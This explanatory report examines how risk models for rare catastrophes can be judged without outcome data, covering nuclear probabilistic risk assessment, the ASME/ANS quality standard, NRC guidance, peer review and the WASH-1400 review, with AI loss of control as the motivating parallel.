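# Validating risk models without outcome data: quality standards, peer review, model comparison and expert calibration, from nuclear power to AI loss of control

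## Why some risk models cannot be tested against outcomes

A risk model estimates how likely some harm is, or how often to expect it. Validating a model means testing its results against the world, usually by comparing its estimates with what happened. For example, an insurer can compare a model of river floods with flood records. If the model predicts that a town will flood once a century, but the records show four floods since 1950, the insurer knows to fix the model. Records of whether the predicted events happened, and how often, are called outcome data.

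For some events, there are hardly any outcome data and no prospect of getting them in time. Examples are damage to the core of a nuclear reactor and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Waiting for loss of control to happen in order to check a forecast of it would defeat the purpose of the forecast. Regulators still want estimates. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act asks developers of the most advanced AI models to model and estimate risks using "state of the art" methods, but according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), it does not define those methods.

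Nuclear engineers have faced the same difficulty for half a century. They rely on four substitutes for outcome data: standards for building models, review by outsiders, comparison of independent analyses, and scoring of experts on questions with known answers.

### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

The nuclear industry's risk model is the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Analysts break an accident into chains of events, give each event a probability or a frequency, and combine them into an overall risk figure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear plants in 1975. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) explains on the NRC's behalf that analysts use a PRA to find out which accidents could happen, how probable each one is, and how much harm it would do. *Probabilistic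 Risk Assessment* (National Research Council, 2014) describes three levels of PRA, based on how far they trace the consequences. Level 1 ends with damage to the core, Level 2 with the release of radioactive material from the containment, and Level 3 with injuries, deaths and economic losses.

The main component of a Level 1 study is the event tree. It starts with a disturbance, called the initiating event, and branches at each safety system or operator action that could succeed or fail. For example, a plant may lose its connection to the electricity grid. Siu and colleagues use an illustrative frequency of 0.05 a year for this event, or once every twenty years on average. The remaining numbers are ours and are also illustrative. When the connection is lost, emergency diesel generators should start, but 1 time in 100 they do not. If they start, cooling pumps must run, and these fail 1 time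 in 10,000. If the generators fail, the operators have a few hours to restore power, and they miss that deadline 1 time in 50.

| Generators | Next step | End state | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (0.99) | Pumps run (0.9999) | Safe | 0.05 × 0.99 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.0495 |
| Start (0.99) | Pumps fail (0.0001) | Core damage | 0.05 × 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.000005 |
| Fail (0.01) | Power back in time (0.98) | Safe | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.00049 |
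| Fail (0.01) | Power not back in time (0.02) | Core damage | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00001 |

The two branches that end in core damage add up to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or one accident in roughly 67,000 years of operation. This sum is the core damage frequency, usually the main result of a nuclear PRA. The NRC uses "core damage" to mean harm to the fuel serious enough that the radioactive material it releases could significantly affect public health if it escaped from the plant. Core damage can occur without the fuel melting or any radioactive material escaping from the plant.

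Each branch probability can come from its own model, such as a fault tree. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as "no generator starts", and works backwards through the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it. If two generators each failed 1 time in 20, independently of each other, both would fail 1 time in 400. The event tree above uses 1 in 100 because a single cause, such as bad fuel, can stop both at once. The 1975 study drew attention to these common-cause failures.

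A full PRA does the same arithmetic over thousands or even millions of sequences. Siu and colleagues found that recent estimates of core damage frequency for 61 American reactor units ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), with a median near 5 × 10⁻⁵.

### What validation can mean

Verification and validation are easy to confuse. Verification checks whether the analysts built the model as specified, so that the software multiplies the correct branches and the tree in the computer matches the tree on paper. Validation checks whether such a figure is right, which here means whether reactor cores suffer damage at the calculated rate. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, gives the engineers' shorthand of "did I build the system right?" for verification and "did I build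 the right system?" for validation.

A method is reliable if different analysts who use it get the same answer, and valid if the answer is right. Ten teams could all compute 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the plant above and all be wrong because they left out the same flood. If their answers were spread over a factor of a hundred, most would have to be wrong. Wide disagreement is therefore much stronger evidence against a method's validity than agreement alone is for it.

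Researchers disagree about whether a model of a complicated real system can be validated, even in principle. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that it cannot. The paper considers computer models of groundwater and rock chemistry, of the kind then used to judge a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It argues that proof is possible only in closed systems such as mathematics. A model of a natural system is open because its inputs are never completely known and its background assumptions may fail at a new site or a later date.

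Oreskes and colleagues argued that a good match with observations does not prove a model true. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors inside one model can cancel, so that a faulty model looks correct. Concluding from the match that the model is true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it is raining because someone who stays in when it rains is at home. A match can confirm a model to a greater or lesser degree, but only ever partially. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had defined a validated model as one that gives "a good representation of the actual processes occurring in a real system", and Oreskes and colleagues held that nobody could ever establish this. They also cited a review of five cases in which investigators went back to groundwater models years later and found that none had predicted the future accurately. The models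 had usually failed because the modellers had a wrong picture of the system or because the system later changed in a way they had not foreseen.

Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, replied that this sets a standard no modeller needs to meet. Rykiel defines validation as showing that a model is acceptable for its intended use because it meets stated performance requirements in a stated context. Validation does not certify that the model is true, and a model may even omit mechanisms that ecologists know exist if its purpose allows. Rykiel also argues that replacing "validation" with "confirmation" would not resolve the dispute, since dictionaries treat the words as synonyms. Rykiel saw the real failing in ecology as modellers declaring their models validated without stating the criteria.

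Rykiel seems to be right about the word "validation", since a regulator deciding whether a plant may change its maintenance schedule only needs a model good enough for that decision. But the reply helps less with a PRA than with a model of a forest. Its main test, operational validation, compares the model's output with observations of the real system, and those observations are missing for core damage frequency. The other tests on Rykiel's list that can be used for systems with few data are weaker, such as asking knowledgeable people whether the model looks reasonable or comparing it with other models.

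Siu and colleagues concede that PRA models "cannot be validated against accident statistics" because the accidents they cover are so rare. They attribute the NRC's confidence in the models to the data behind each model's parts, to reviews of the models, and to inspections and studies of lesser incidents that have revealed problems in the models.

Parts of a risk model are easier to test than the whole, because components such as generators and pumps fail often enough to count. NRC studies compared the failure rates in older PRAs with operating experience and found them generally consistent for components and for four of five types of safety system. There were too few data to judge the fifth. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because analysts derive component failure rates from operating experience. It also doesn't test the structure of the tree, so a PRA can have accurate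 numbers on every branch and still omit the accident that happens.

### How long a clean record would have to be

How much experience would it take to test the headline figure directly? Suppose an event has not happened in n trials, and suppose each trial carries the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising the clean record becomes, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

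(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule also works for rates. PRA analysts usually treat accidents as random events with a constant frequency λ. The chance of no accidents in T years is then e^(−λT), and setting that equal to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/T.

Supporting a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year in this way therefore takes about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident. The IAEA's reactor database listed 415 reactors in operation in January 2026. It would take a fleet of that size more than 700 years to accumulate that much operating time, with no accidents and no changes to the reactors that altered the risk.

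For loss of control, there is only one world to observe, and general-purpose AI systems have been in wide use for perhaps four years. With n = 4, the rule gives 0.75. This is the correct bound for a yearly rate, but it overstates the yearly probability because the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p is inaccurate when p is large. Solving (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05 exactly gives about 53%. Four years without loss of control therefore cannot rule out a yearly risk of one in two at 95% confidence. Even this bound assumes that the risk was the same in each of the four years and will be the same next year, although the AI systems of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2022.

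### The record of the world's reactors

Nuclear power has much more operating experience, and has had some accidents. The IAEA counts 20,551 reactor-years of operation. If there had been no accidents in that time, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound on the accident rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. That is still above the highest of the American PRA estimates, so even an accident-free record could not have confirmed them.

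Siu and colleagues count six core-damage accidents in 15,182 reactor-years to the end of 2013: Fermi 1 (an early American reactor), Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and three units at Fukushima Daiichi. This gives a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year (90% interval 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 7 × 10⁻⁴), about eight times the median of the American PRA figures. If there have been no more such accidents since, the rate has fallen to about 3 × 10⁻⁴.

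*Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju, 2016) concludes from a Bayesian analysis that the accident record rules out the industry's PRA results at a very high level of confidence, and that no reasonable allowance for differences in safety standards between regions or over time would change this. The NRC disagrees. Siu and colleagues object that an average over the world's reactors treats them as if they all had the same design and operating conditions. But risk depends heavily on the details of each plant, and operators have made many safety improvements, some in response to the accidents being counted. The NRC has a stake in the dispute because its own methods were under attack, and one of its commissioners started the project behind this reply because he thought the criticism after Fukushima rested on an oversimplified analysis.

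Published estimates also depend on what counts as an accident. Those that Siu and colleagues collected range from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³, partly because some analysts count eleven accidents and others three. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) reports that no authoritative and comprehensive public record of accidents exists, so it reconstructs one from the literature.

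How the accidents are counted strongly affects how improbable the record looks. At 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, about one accident would be expected in 20,551 reactor-years, and the probability of six or more is below 1 in 1,000. But the three cores at Fukushima failed in the same disaster. Counting them once leaves four accidents, and the probability of four or more is about 2%. If Fermi 1 is also excluded, as in one of the published estimates, three accidents remain, and the probability of three or more is about 9%. American light water reactors (those cooled by ordinary water, which leaves out Fermi 1) have had one accident, Three Mile Island, in some 3,840 reactor-years. The PRA median implies 0.2 accidents in that many reactor-years, and the probability of at least one is about 17%.

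The accidents are therefore fairly good evidence that the world's reactors, taken together over their whole history, have been riskier than recent American PRAs report, but poor evidence about whether those PRAs are right for the plants they describe. If plants differ too much for past accidents elsewhere to count against a PRA, as the exchangeability objection holds, then accident-free years elsewhere cannot count in its favour either.

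An accident at a single plant does not settle whether its risk estimate was right either. According to the National Research Council, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi had estimated before 2011 that the plant's core damage frequency was about 1 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, using PRAs that covered only internal events and so left out tsunamis. The accident does not refute that estimate, since unlikely events happen. The omission of tsunamis is a better explanation than bad luck, but counting accidents would not have been enough to find it without inspecting the model.

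Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) take a middle position in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*. They regard PRA as well developed but weak at estimating overall risk in absolute terms. They would complement it with statistics, including statistics on precursors, the lesser events that could have led to something worse. Siu and colleagues concede that a large gap between the global record and PRA results is a useful reason for analysts to re-examine their standard practices.

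### What is left to check

AI risk modelling has the same problem and almost no record to draw on. Drawing on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, Jackson and colleagues argue that a risk model never validated against outcomes "cannot be shown to be valid", yet those outcomes are what the model is meant to help people avoid. Near misses might stand in for catastrophes, but they are poorly documented. In their view, the difficult question is which validation standards are both achievable and sufficient to justify using AI risk models.

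The workshop did not resolve this problem, and participants acknowledged that their suggestions were partial. One suggestion was sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to see which ones change the result. This can show that a model is stable, but a wrong model can be stable too. Another was to test single steps by experiment, for example by measuring how much access to an AI model helps novice hackers with a task and comparing the result with the estimate in the risk model. Like pump data in a PRA, such experiments test one branch of the tree without testing the whole tree. Jackson and colleagues' research priorities include a review of how other fields judge the quality of their models.

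What to look for in those fields depends on where a model can go wrong. Nuclear analysts sort the uncertainty in a PRA into three kinds:

- Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the input numbers. The chance that the generators fail might be 0.01, or it might be 0.03.
- Model uncertainty is doubt about the structure. The storm that cut the grid connection might also make it harder to restore power, in which case the tree should not treat the two as separate.
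- Completeness uncertainty is doubt about what the model leaves out, whether the analysts set it aside on purpose or never thought of it.

Analysts usually carry parameter uncertainty through the calculation, explore model uncertainty by changing assumptions one at a time, and do not quantify completeness uncertainty. In most of the older full-scope PRAs that Siu and colleagues reviewed, the 95th percentile for core damage frequency is nearly ten times the 5th percentile or more. That spread generally reflects only parameter uncertainty, so a reader who takes it for the total uncertainty will be overconfident.

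Completeness may well be the largest of the three worries for AI. Jackson and colleagues warn that a model covering only a fraction of the possible scenarios gives something closer to a lower bound on the risk than to an estimate of it, and for loss of control there are no historical cases from which to list the scenarios.

The four substitutes differ in which of these errors they can detect, and all four can miss an error that the models, reviewers and experts share. A quality standard can expose a missing element, such as an analysis of fires or a documented basis for a number, but only if the people who wrote the standard knew to ask for it. Peer review by qualified people who did not help build the model can catch wrong numbers, doubtful structure and omissions, within the limits of the reviewers' own knowledge. A comparison exercise, in which several teams analyse the same system separately,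 reveals model uncertainty because the spread of their answers shows how much the result depends on who did the analysis. Scoring experts on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, tests calibration, which is how closely the experts' stated probabilities match how often the events occur. These scores therefore help in assessing parameter uncertainty where the numbers come from judgement.

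## Quality standards: what a conforming risk model has been shown to have

A quality standard for risk models lists what a model must contain and what its builders must document. American nuclear plants use a standard maintained by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS). ASME published the first version in 2002. It covered only internal events, mostly equipment failures and human errors, at plants running at power. ANS published standards for external hazards such as earthquakes in 2003 and for internal fires in 2007, and the societies combined all three in 2008. The latest edition is the *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024). A large early release puts a lot of radioactive material into the environment before people nearby can get to safety.

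### How the standard is built

The standard defines "what" a PRA needs but not "how" to do it, according to ASME's (2013) training manual for the 2009 edition. That edition divides a PRA for internal events into eight technical elements. The NRC described most of them in *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (2002), a draft of its own guidance, and said that a PRA missing any element listed there was not complete. The previous section's example of a plant that lost its grid connection illustrates what each of the eight elements covers.

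| Technical element | The analyst's task | In the lost-grid example |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | List the disturbances and estimate how often each occurs | Loss of the grid, 0.05 a year |
| Success criteria | Work out the minimum that must function to protect the core | How many generators the plant needs, and how soon |
| Accident sequences | Set out the courses that events could take | The branches of the event tree |
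| Systems | Find the combinations of failures that disable a system | The fault tree for "no generator starts" |
| Human reliability | Estimate the chance of human error | Operators miss the deadline 1 time in 50 |
| Data | Estimate failure rates from experience | Pumps fail 1 time in 10,000 |
| Quantification | Combine the numbers and find what drives the result | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year |
| Large early release | Estimate how often core damage leads to such a release | Not modelled |

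Each element has a few high-level requirements, each stating an aim in a sentence. The 2009 edition has forty of them for internal events. One requires analysts to identify initiating events in a "reasonably complete" way. Supporting requirements under each high-level requirement set particular tasks. IE-C6, for example, is the sixth supporting requirement under the third high-level requirement (C) for initiating events (IE).

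Many supporting requirements have had stricter and looser versions, called capability categories. The NRC summarised them in *Assessing the Technical Adequacy of the Advanced Light-Water Reactor Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2016), its guidance for reactors not yet built. Category I is the least detailed and most generic, Category II is the state of practice, and Category III is the state of the art. For example, Category II requires analysts to interview plant staff about initiating events the analysts may have overlooked, and to review the plant's own precursors. Category I requires neither, and Category III requires a review of precursors across the industry.

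Data guidelines from the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, quote the NRC's expectation that Category II is enough for most uses (EPRI, 2013). ASME and ANS dropped Category III, the top category, in 2022. They reasoned that Category II already requires refined analysis of whatever matters most to the risk, and that a standard should only set minimum requirements. Category III had been the one described as "state of the art", a phrase the European Union's AI code also uses.

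### One requirement, from its text to the evidence

IE-C6 covers screening, which means dropping an initiating event from the model without analysing it further. It deserves attention because a dropped event adds nothing to the core damage frequency, however wrong the reason for dropping it. The NRC rewrote the requirement for new reactors in the detailed tables of its 2016 guidance, which are also available online as the NRC's *DC COL ISG 028*. Under the new text, an analyst may drop an event that meets any one of four conditions:

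- It happens less than once in a million reactor-years on average, and core damage would also require at least two trains (duplicate sets of safety equipment) to fail for reasons unrelated to the event.
- It happens less than once in ten million reactor-years, and it neither damages the core directly nor opens a path out of the containment.
- It happens less than once in a hundred million reactor-years.
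- It does not lead to a shutdown of the plant. If this depends on operators fixing the problem in time, the chance that they and their equipment fail must be no more than 1 in 100,000.

Suppose an analyst wants to use the first condition to drop a pipe break with an estimated frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year, because two pump trains would still protect the core. The frequency estimate needs a documented source, such as failure records for similar pipes, and must meet the standard's separate data requirements. The claim about the pumps needs drawings and system models showing that water from the break cannot reach both pumps, and that the pumps do not share a power supply or cooling line that the break would disable. If the plant is still only a design, the analyst must also record which parts of this argument are assumptions. The NRC added checks that the dropped events do not amount to a significant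 share of the risk.

If the two trains fail together 1 time in 1,000, dropping the pipe break lowers the calculated core damage frequency by only 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year. But if the analyst has misread a drawing and the water floods both pumps, every such break damages the core, and the model omits 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year. That is less than 1% of the median core damage frequency for American reactors, but four times the total for a new design with a calculated frequency of 1 × 10⁻⁷ a year. The NRC lowered the thresholds because the standard's own screening criteria can be orders of magnitude above the total risk of a new design.

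The fourth condition shows that an analyst can meet a requirement without testing the result. By the 3/n rule, no plant will ever collect enough failure-free attempts to support a probability as low as 1 in 100,000, so the analyst calculates the probability under the standard's requirements for human reliability analysis. The evidence for meeting one requirement is therefore often that the analyst has met another. For pumps, this chain of requirements ends in counts of real failures, but for rare human errors it can end in a method that nobody has tested at such low probabilities.

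### How regulators use it

The NRC set out its current framework in December 2020 in *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities*, better known as Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3 (*RG 1.200, Rev. 3*). Plant owners don't have to follow it, but it describes one route that the NRC will accept. The owner first builds a base PRA, a model of the plant as built and operated that later studies draw on. An outside team then reviews the model against the standard. If the owner has followed the guide, NRC staff concentrate on the base PRA's key assumptions and the weaknesses that the outside team reported, instead of reviewing the model in depth.

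The NRC judges a base PRA by its scope, its level of detail, its technical elements and how closely it represents the real plant. The agency used to call the result "PRA quality" or "technical adequacy" and now calls it "acceptability". In 2020, it endorsed the 2009 edition of the ASME/ANS standard, with exceptions and clarifications. ASME and ANS substantially revised the standard in 2022, adding many supporting requirements and a section on newly developed methods. The 2024 edition made mainly editorial changes and expanded only two requirements. In March 2025, the NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* page still listed endorsement of the 2022 edition as planned.

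An executive order of May 2025 requires a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations and guidance (NRC, 2026). In July 2026 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2026) reviewed proposed rules that would set requirements according to risk, so that small and advanced reactors would face different requirements from large ones. This would seem to make regulation depend more on risk estimates that analysts make before a reactor has run.

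British regulators rely less on conformity and keep more of the judgement for themselves. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wrote *Adequacy of probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) modelling and supporting analysis* (2024) for its own inspectors ("PSA" is the British name for PRA). It sets broad principles, for example that the model should reflect the current design and cover all permitted operating states, along with detailed expectations for reviewing power plants. It does not prescribe methods, and a plant's owner may use alternatives that lead to "equally valid outcomes". Inspectors judge these case by case, with outside experts if necessary, and must also judge whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. They have no more outcome data than American peer reviewers, so they have to assess whether an alternative is equally valid by how well it is argued.

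### From "meets the standard" to "the number is right"

It is tempting to conclude that if a PRA meets the standard, people can rely on its core damage frequency. That conclusion needs at least five premises:

1. The requirements cover everything that matters to the plant's risk.
2. The model really meets them.
3. The methods that the analysts chose give correct answers.
4. The data fit the plant.
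5. Any remaining error is too small to change the decision.

The history of the standard counts against the first premise. A PRA could conform to the 2002 version without modelling fires or earthquakes. The 2024 edition covers both, but still applies only to reactors at power, so a conforming model may leave out accidents during shutdown. In 2022, ASME and ANS also clarified the requirements for high winds and external floods, after lessons from PRAs of hazards that analysts had less experience modelling. Committees add requirements as they learn what models have missed, and there is no reason to think they have found every omission.

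Peer reviewers, whose work the next section describes, judge whether a model meets the requirements. Some requirements are worded loosely enough that two competent reviewers could disagree, for example about whether a list of initiating events is "reasonably complete", especially for an unusual plant.

The third premise is weaker than it looks because the standard leaves the choice of method open. Two teams can both conform, use different methods for human error and get different results. Analysts can reduce this freedom by using what the industry calls a consensus method. EPRI's *Public/Internal Events* page defines this as a method that the NRC "has used or accepted" for the application in question, so a method can qualify without a record of correct predictions. Some methods do have such a record. The NRC's 2002 draft, for instance, expected analysts to work out success criteria with validated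 computer codes. Engineers can test a code for heat and water flow in a laboratory, but they can't test a whole accident sequence there, such as a rare flood followed by a tired operator's mistake.

The fourth premise is the strongest for a plant that has run for decades. Its owner has records of how often its pumps failed to start, and can combine them with figures from other plants. EPRI's guidelines recommend using as much of the plant's own history as possible, and industry data where that history is too limited.

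A finding that a model conforms to the standard does not include a margin of error. The standard requires analysts to document their assumptions and sources of uncertainty, but documenting uncertainty does not show that it is small. The numerical checks mostly test the calculation itself. For example, analysts drop very improbable sequences to keep the calculation manageable, and the 2002 draft requires that this change the core damage frequency by less than one significant figure. A model with the wrong initiating events could still pass this check.

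A conforming model has a defined scope, numbers that an outsider can trace to their sources, and methods that someone has had to defend. These make errors easier to find, which is an advantage over a number with no documented basis. But they don't prove that the estimated core damage frequency is accurate, because none of them involves checking it against actual outcomes. The true frequency is unknown, so nobody can measure whether conforming PRAs come closer to it than other PRAs do.

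### Adequate for a stated use

Defenders of the standard can reply that this argument is against a claim they don't make. Under RG 1.200, a PRA is acceptable for a particular application, and its scope and detail only need to match that application. An owner who wants more time to repair a diesel generator may need only part of the model, while one who wants to rank all the plant's equipment by its importance to safety may need all of it. If the model leaves out a hazard, the owner has to deal with it another way, such as by showing that even a pessimistic estimate would not matter or by limiting the application. The PRA is also only one input to the decision, alongside conventional engineering analysis.

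This is a good reply for many decisions, because they depend on a change in risk and not on the total. Consider the lost-grid plant again. Suppose that taking one of its two generators out for repair raises the chance of having no emergency power from 0.01 to 0.05. The core damage frequency then rises from 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ to about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. A repair of three days adds a core damage probability of roughly

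(4 × 10⁻⁵) × 3/365 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷

Now suppose the model omits a tsunami that would damage the core once in 10,000 years, whether or not a generator was under repair. The true total risk would be nearly eight times the published figure, but the repair would still add about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The PRA would badly underestimate the plant's total risk but still be adequate for this decision.

Other omissions would make both figures wrong. If the analysts had missed a kind of storm that doubles how often the plant loses grid power, the added risk would double too. The reply therefore works only if the errors lie outside the part of the model that the decision uses, which the owner has to argue separately. It doesn't help someone whose stated use is the total itself, such as a government that wants to know how likely loss of control is.

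### What a standard needs before anyone can write it

Most supporting requirements generalise from what analysts have already done at real plants. To write them, a committee needs a reasonably settled design, methods that practitioners accept, and data on how the components fail. The NRC's 2016 guidance covers a case where some of these are missing, a light-water reactor that does not yet exist. NRC staff went through the ASME/ANS standard, which was written for operating reactors, to see which requirements an applicant could meet for such a reactor. The entries in their summary break down as follows (one requirement appears in two rows, those for procedures and interviews).

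| What the applicant may lack | Requirements affected | What the applicant uses instead |
|---|---|---|
| A site | 47 | Assumed site characteristics, to compare with the real site later |
| Equipment layout and cable routes | 12 | Design documents and general engineering practice |
| Operating history and failure data | 16 | Data from other plants |
| Procedures and maintenance practices | 31 | Design guidance and typical industry practice |
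| Experienced plant staff to interview | 6 | Mostly interviews with people who know the design |
| A finished plant to walk through | 20 | The design information available so far |

These substitutes are sensible, but some of them make the standard easier to meet just when there is less evidence. One supporting requirement is that analysts search the plant's own experience for initiating events, to make the list as complete as possible. A plant that has never run has none, so the NRC marks the requirement "Not Applicable". Category I is also generally enough at this stage. In return, applicants must document the extra assumptions and uncertainties, and how these limit the use of the results.

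Outside review is also harder, because few people outside the design organisation know a new design in detail. The NRC does not require a peer review of the PRA for a design certification application, so its own staff may have to do more of the review. *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395* (2022), an unofficial NRC draft of the next revision of RG 1.200, allows a more in-depth staff review of new reactors where applicants cannot follow parts of the guide. For construction permits, which come even earlier, the agency issued separate interim guidance, *Content of Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Information*, in January 2026.

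So far this section has covered light-water reactors, which resemble the plants the standard was written for. Designs that use gas, liquid metal or molten salt needed a different standard. The main risk measure, core damage frequency, also had to change, because a reactor with liquid fuel has no solid core to damage. ASME set up a group on new reactors in 2006, which instead measured risk by the frequency of radiation doses and other consequences, since these apply to any type of reactor. The group issued a trial version in 2013, and developers in several countries tried it on their designs, including a pebble-bed reactor in China. The full standard was ASME/ANS's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Standard for Advanced Non-Light Water Reactor Nuclear Power Plants* (2021).

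The NRC still endorses this standard only provisionally. It issued a trial guide, RG 1.247, in March 2022, and the trial period ended in May 2024 with technical issues unresolved. In August 2026 the agency reissued the guide with minimal changes as *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), for a new three-year trial period. NRC staff want to settle the open issues by testing the guide on actual applications. A final version is therefore unlikely before late 2029, more than twenty years after work on the standard began, even though its writers could borrow from the light-water standards wherever those applied.

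## Independent peer review: what reviewers examine and what they have found

A standard is only useful if somebody checks that models meet it, and in the American nuclear industry peer reviewers do this. The confidence that a favourable report deserves depends on how many errors reviewers catch and which kinds they miss.

### How a review works

Owners of boiling water reactors developed the procedure in 1997, and owners of other American reactors adapted it. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, now issues the guidance. NEI's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Peer Review Process Guidance* (2006) sets out eleven steps, which take about ten weeks from the first letter to the final report. NEI's *External Hazards PRA Peer Review Process Guidelines* (2012) extended the procedure to earthquakes, high winds and floods. Some details have changed since, and in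 December 2018 NEI was still revising a newer guide, *Performance of PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME/ANS PRA Standard* (2017).

NEI calls the make-up of the review team the most important part of the process. A team usually has five or six people, some from other utilities and some from contractors. A utility employee needs a relevant degree, five years in the nuclear field and three in a speciality such as human reliability, while a contractor needs ten years in the field and five in the speciality. Everyone must have worked on or managed at least one PRA. Nobody from the utility that owns the model may take part, and contractors may not review their own work. However, the owner helps choose the team, together with a coordinator from its owners group, an association of utilities with similar reactors.

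Before the visit, the owner should assess its own model against the review criteria and send the team the model's documentation. The reviewers then spend a week at the plant, where they question the analysts and go through the model element by element. They also walk around the plant to look for places where one flood or fire could disable several systems. They may ask the owner to rerun the model with a different assumption, and they check how the owner keeps the model up to date as the plant changes.

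Reviewers can't check a whole PRA in a week, so they sample it in two ways. A "horizontal slice" is a broad look across a whole element. In the lost-grid example, they might check that every initiating event on the list has a frequency and a source. A "vertical slice" follows one item through its supporting detail, for example from the core-damage sequence to the fault tree for "no generator starts", and then to the plant's records of generator tests. If something looks wrong, they examine more of the PRA. This sampling is good at finding repeated errors, such as a mistake the analysts made with every pump, because almost any slice will contain an example. Reviewers can easily miss an error that affects a single event.

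Two or three reviewers examine each element and propose grades, and the whole team decides them by consensus. Under the 2006 procedure, reviewers give each element one of four grades. Under the 2012 guidelines, they assign each supporting requirement a capability category from the ASME/ANS standard or mark it "Not Met". Neither procedure includes an overall grade for the PRA. The team also writes "facts and observations", which are more useful than the grades. Each describes a particular problem, and the team classifies it as a finding or a suggestion.

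### What happens to the findings

After the reviewers leave, the owner decides how to respond to each finding. According to an October 2014 NRC working draft with comments from industry (NRC, 2014), no explicit guidance existed on how to close a finding. An owner usually recorded its answer, called a "disposition", and changed the model if it saw fit. The only accepted way to close a finding for good was another peer review. Until then, the owner had to report the finding again in each application that relied on the PRA, and NRC staff often had to ask whether the problem had been solved.

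Some dispositions recorded only that the owner disagreed with the reviewers. In others, the owner dismissed a finding as "documentation only", a label that NRC staff thought owners overused. But if reviewers cannot assess a requirement because documents are missing, nobody has reviewed that part of the model. The staff also noted that full repeat reviews appeared to be rare. An owner who keeps the same methods does not need one, even after significant changes to the plant's design.

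The draft also said that the quality of recent reviews could vary considerably, especially for hazards such as earthquakes, partly because few qualified reviewers were available and experienced ones were retiring. *Objective 3*, an undated paper from the same discussions between the NRC and industry, treats the problem as mostly one of paperwork. It says that questions about reviewers' qualifications had "occasionally arisen" because résumés left out relevant experience, and suggests that the owner check the résumés before the visit. Better résumés would help if the reviewers are already qualified, but would not relieve a shortage of earthquake experts.

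### The Reactor Safety Study

The most famous peer review of a PRA examined the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), the first comprehensive PRA. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began the study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). About sixty scientists worked on it for three years. The NRC announced in a press release, which its chairman later quoted to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

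The study did have a first peer review. Its authors circulated a draft in 1974 and received more than 1,800 pages of comments. But critics objected to how the authors had handled them, and Congressman Morris Udall asked the NRC for a fresh look. In 1977, the agency appointed seven people with a wide range of views on nuclear safety, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis. Their report, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the first review "defective in many ways". It gave several reasons:

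- Reviewers had too little time between the draft and the final version, and few organisations could afford to do the job properly.
- Much of the country's expertise worked for the reactor industry, "where there were surely some inhibitions".
- The study was almost impossible to follow. It was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and readers who looked for the basis of a number went from appendix to appendix without finding it.
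- The summary for the public made nuclear power look acceptable, so many comments were about that and not about the calculations.
- The study's staff were often defensive, and evaded some good criticisms.

One company's reviewer told the group that it had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 of them remained in the final version. These are the company's own figures, and they are hard to reconcile because it also judged that the authors had dealt adequately with 18 of the 45, which would leave 27. By either figure, many of the criticisms did not lead to a correction.

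Lewis and colleagues found further mistakes, and two of them show what a careful outsider can catch. In reply to a comment about contaminated groundwater, the study's authors had written that strontium-90 in a small river would stay well below the permitted concentration. But their own figures had more than 100 curies a day entering a river that carries about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ litres a day. That gives

100 / (3.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹ curies per litre

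which was ten times the limit for drinking water at the time.

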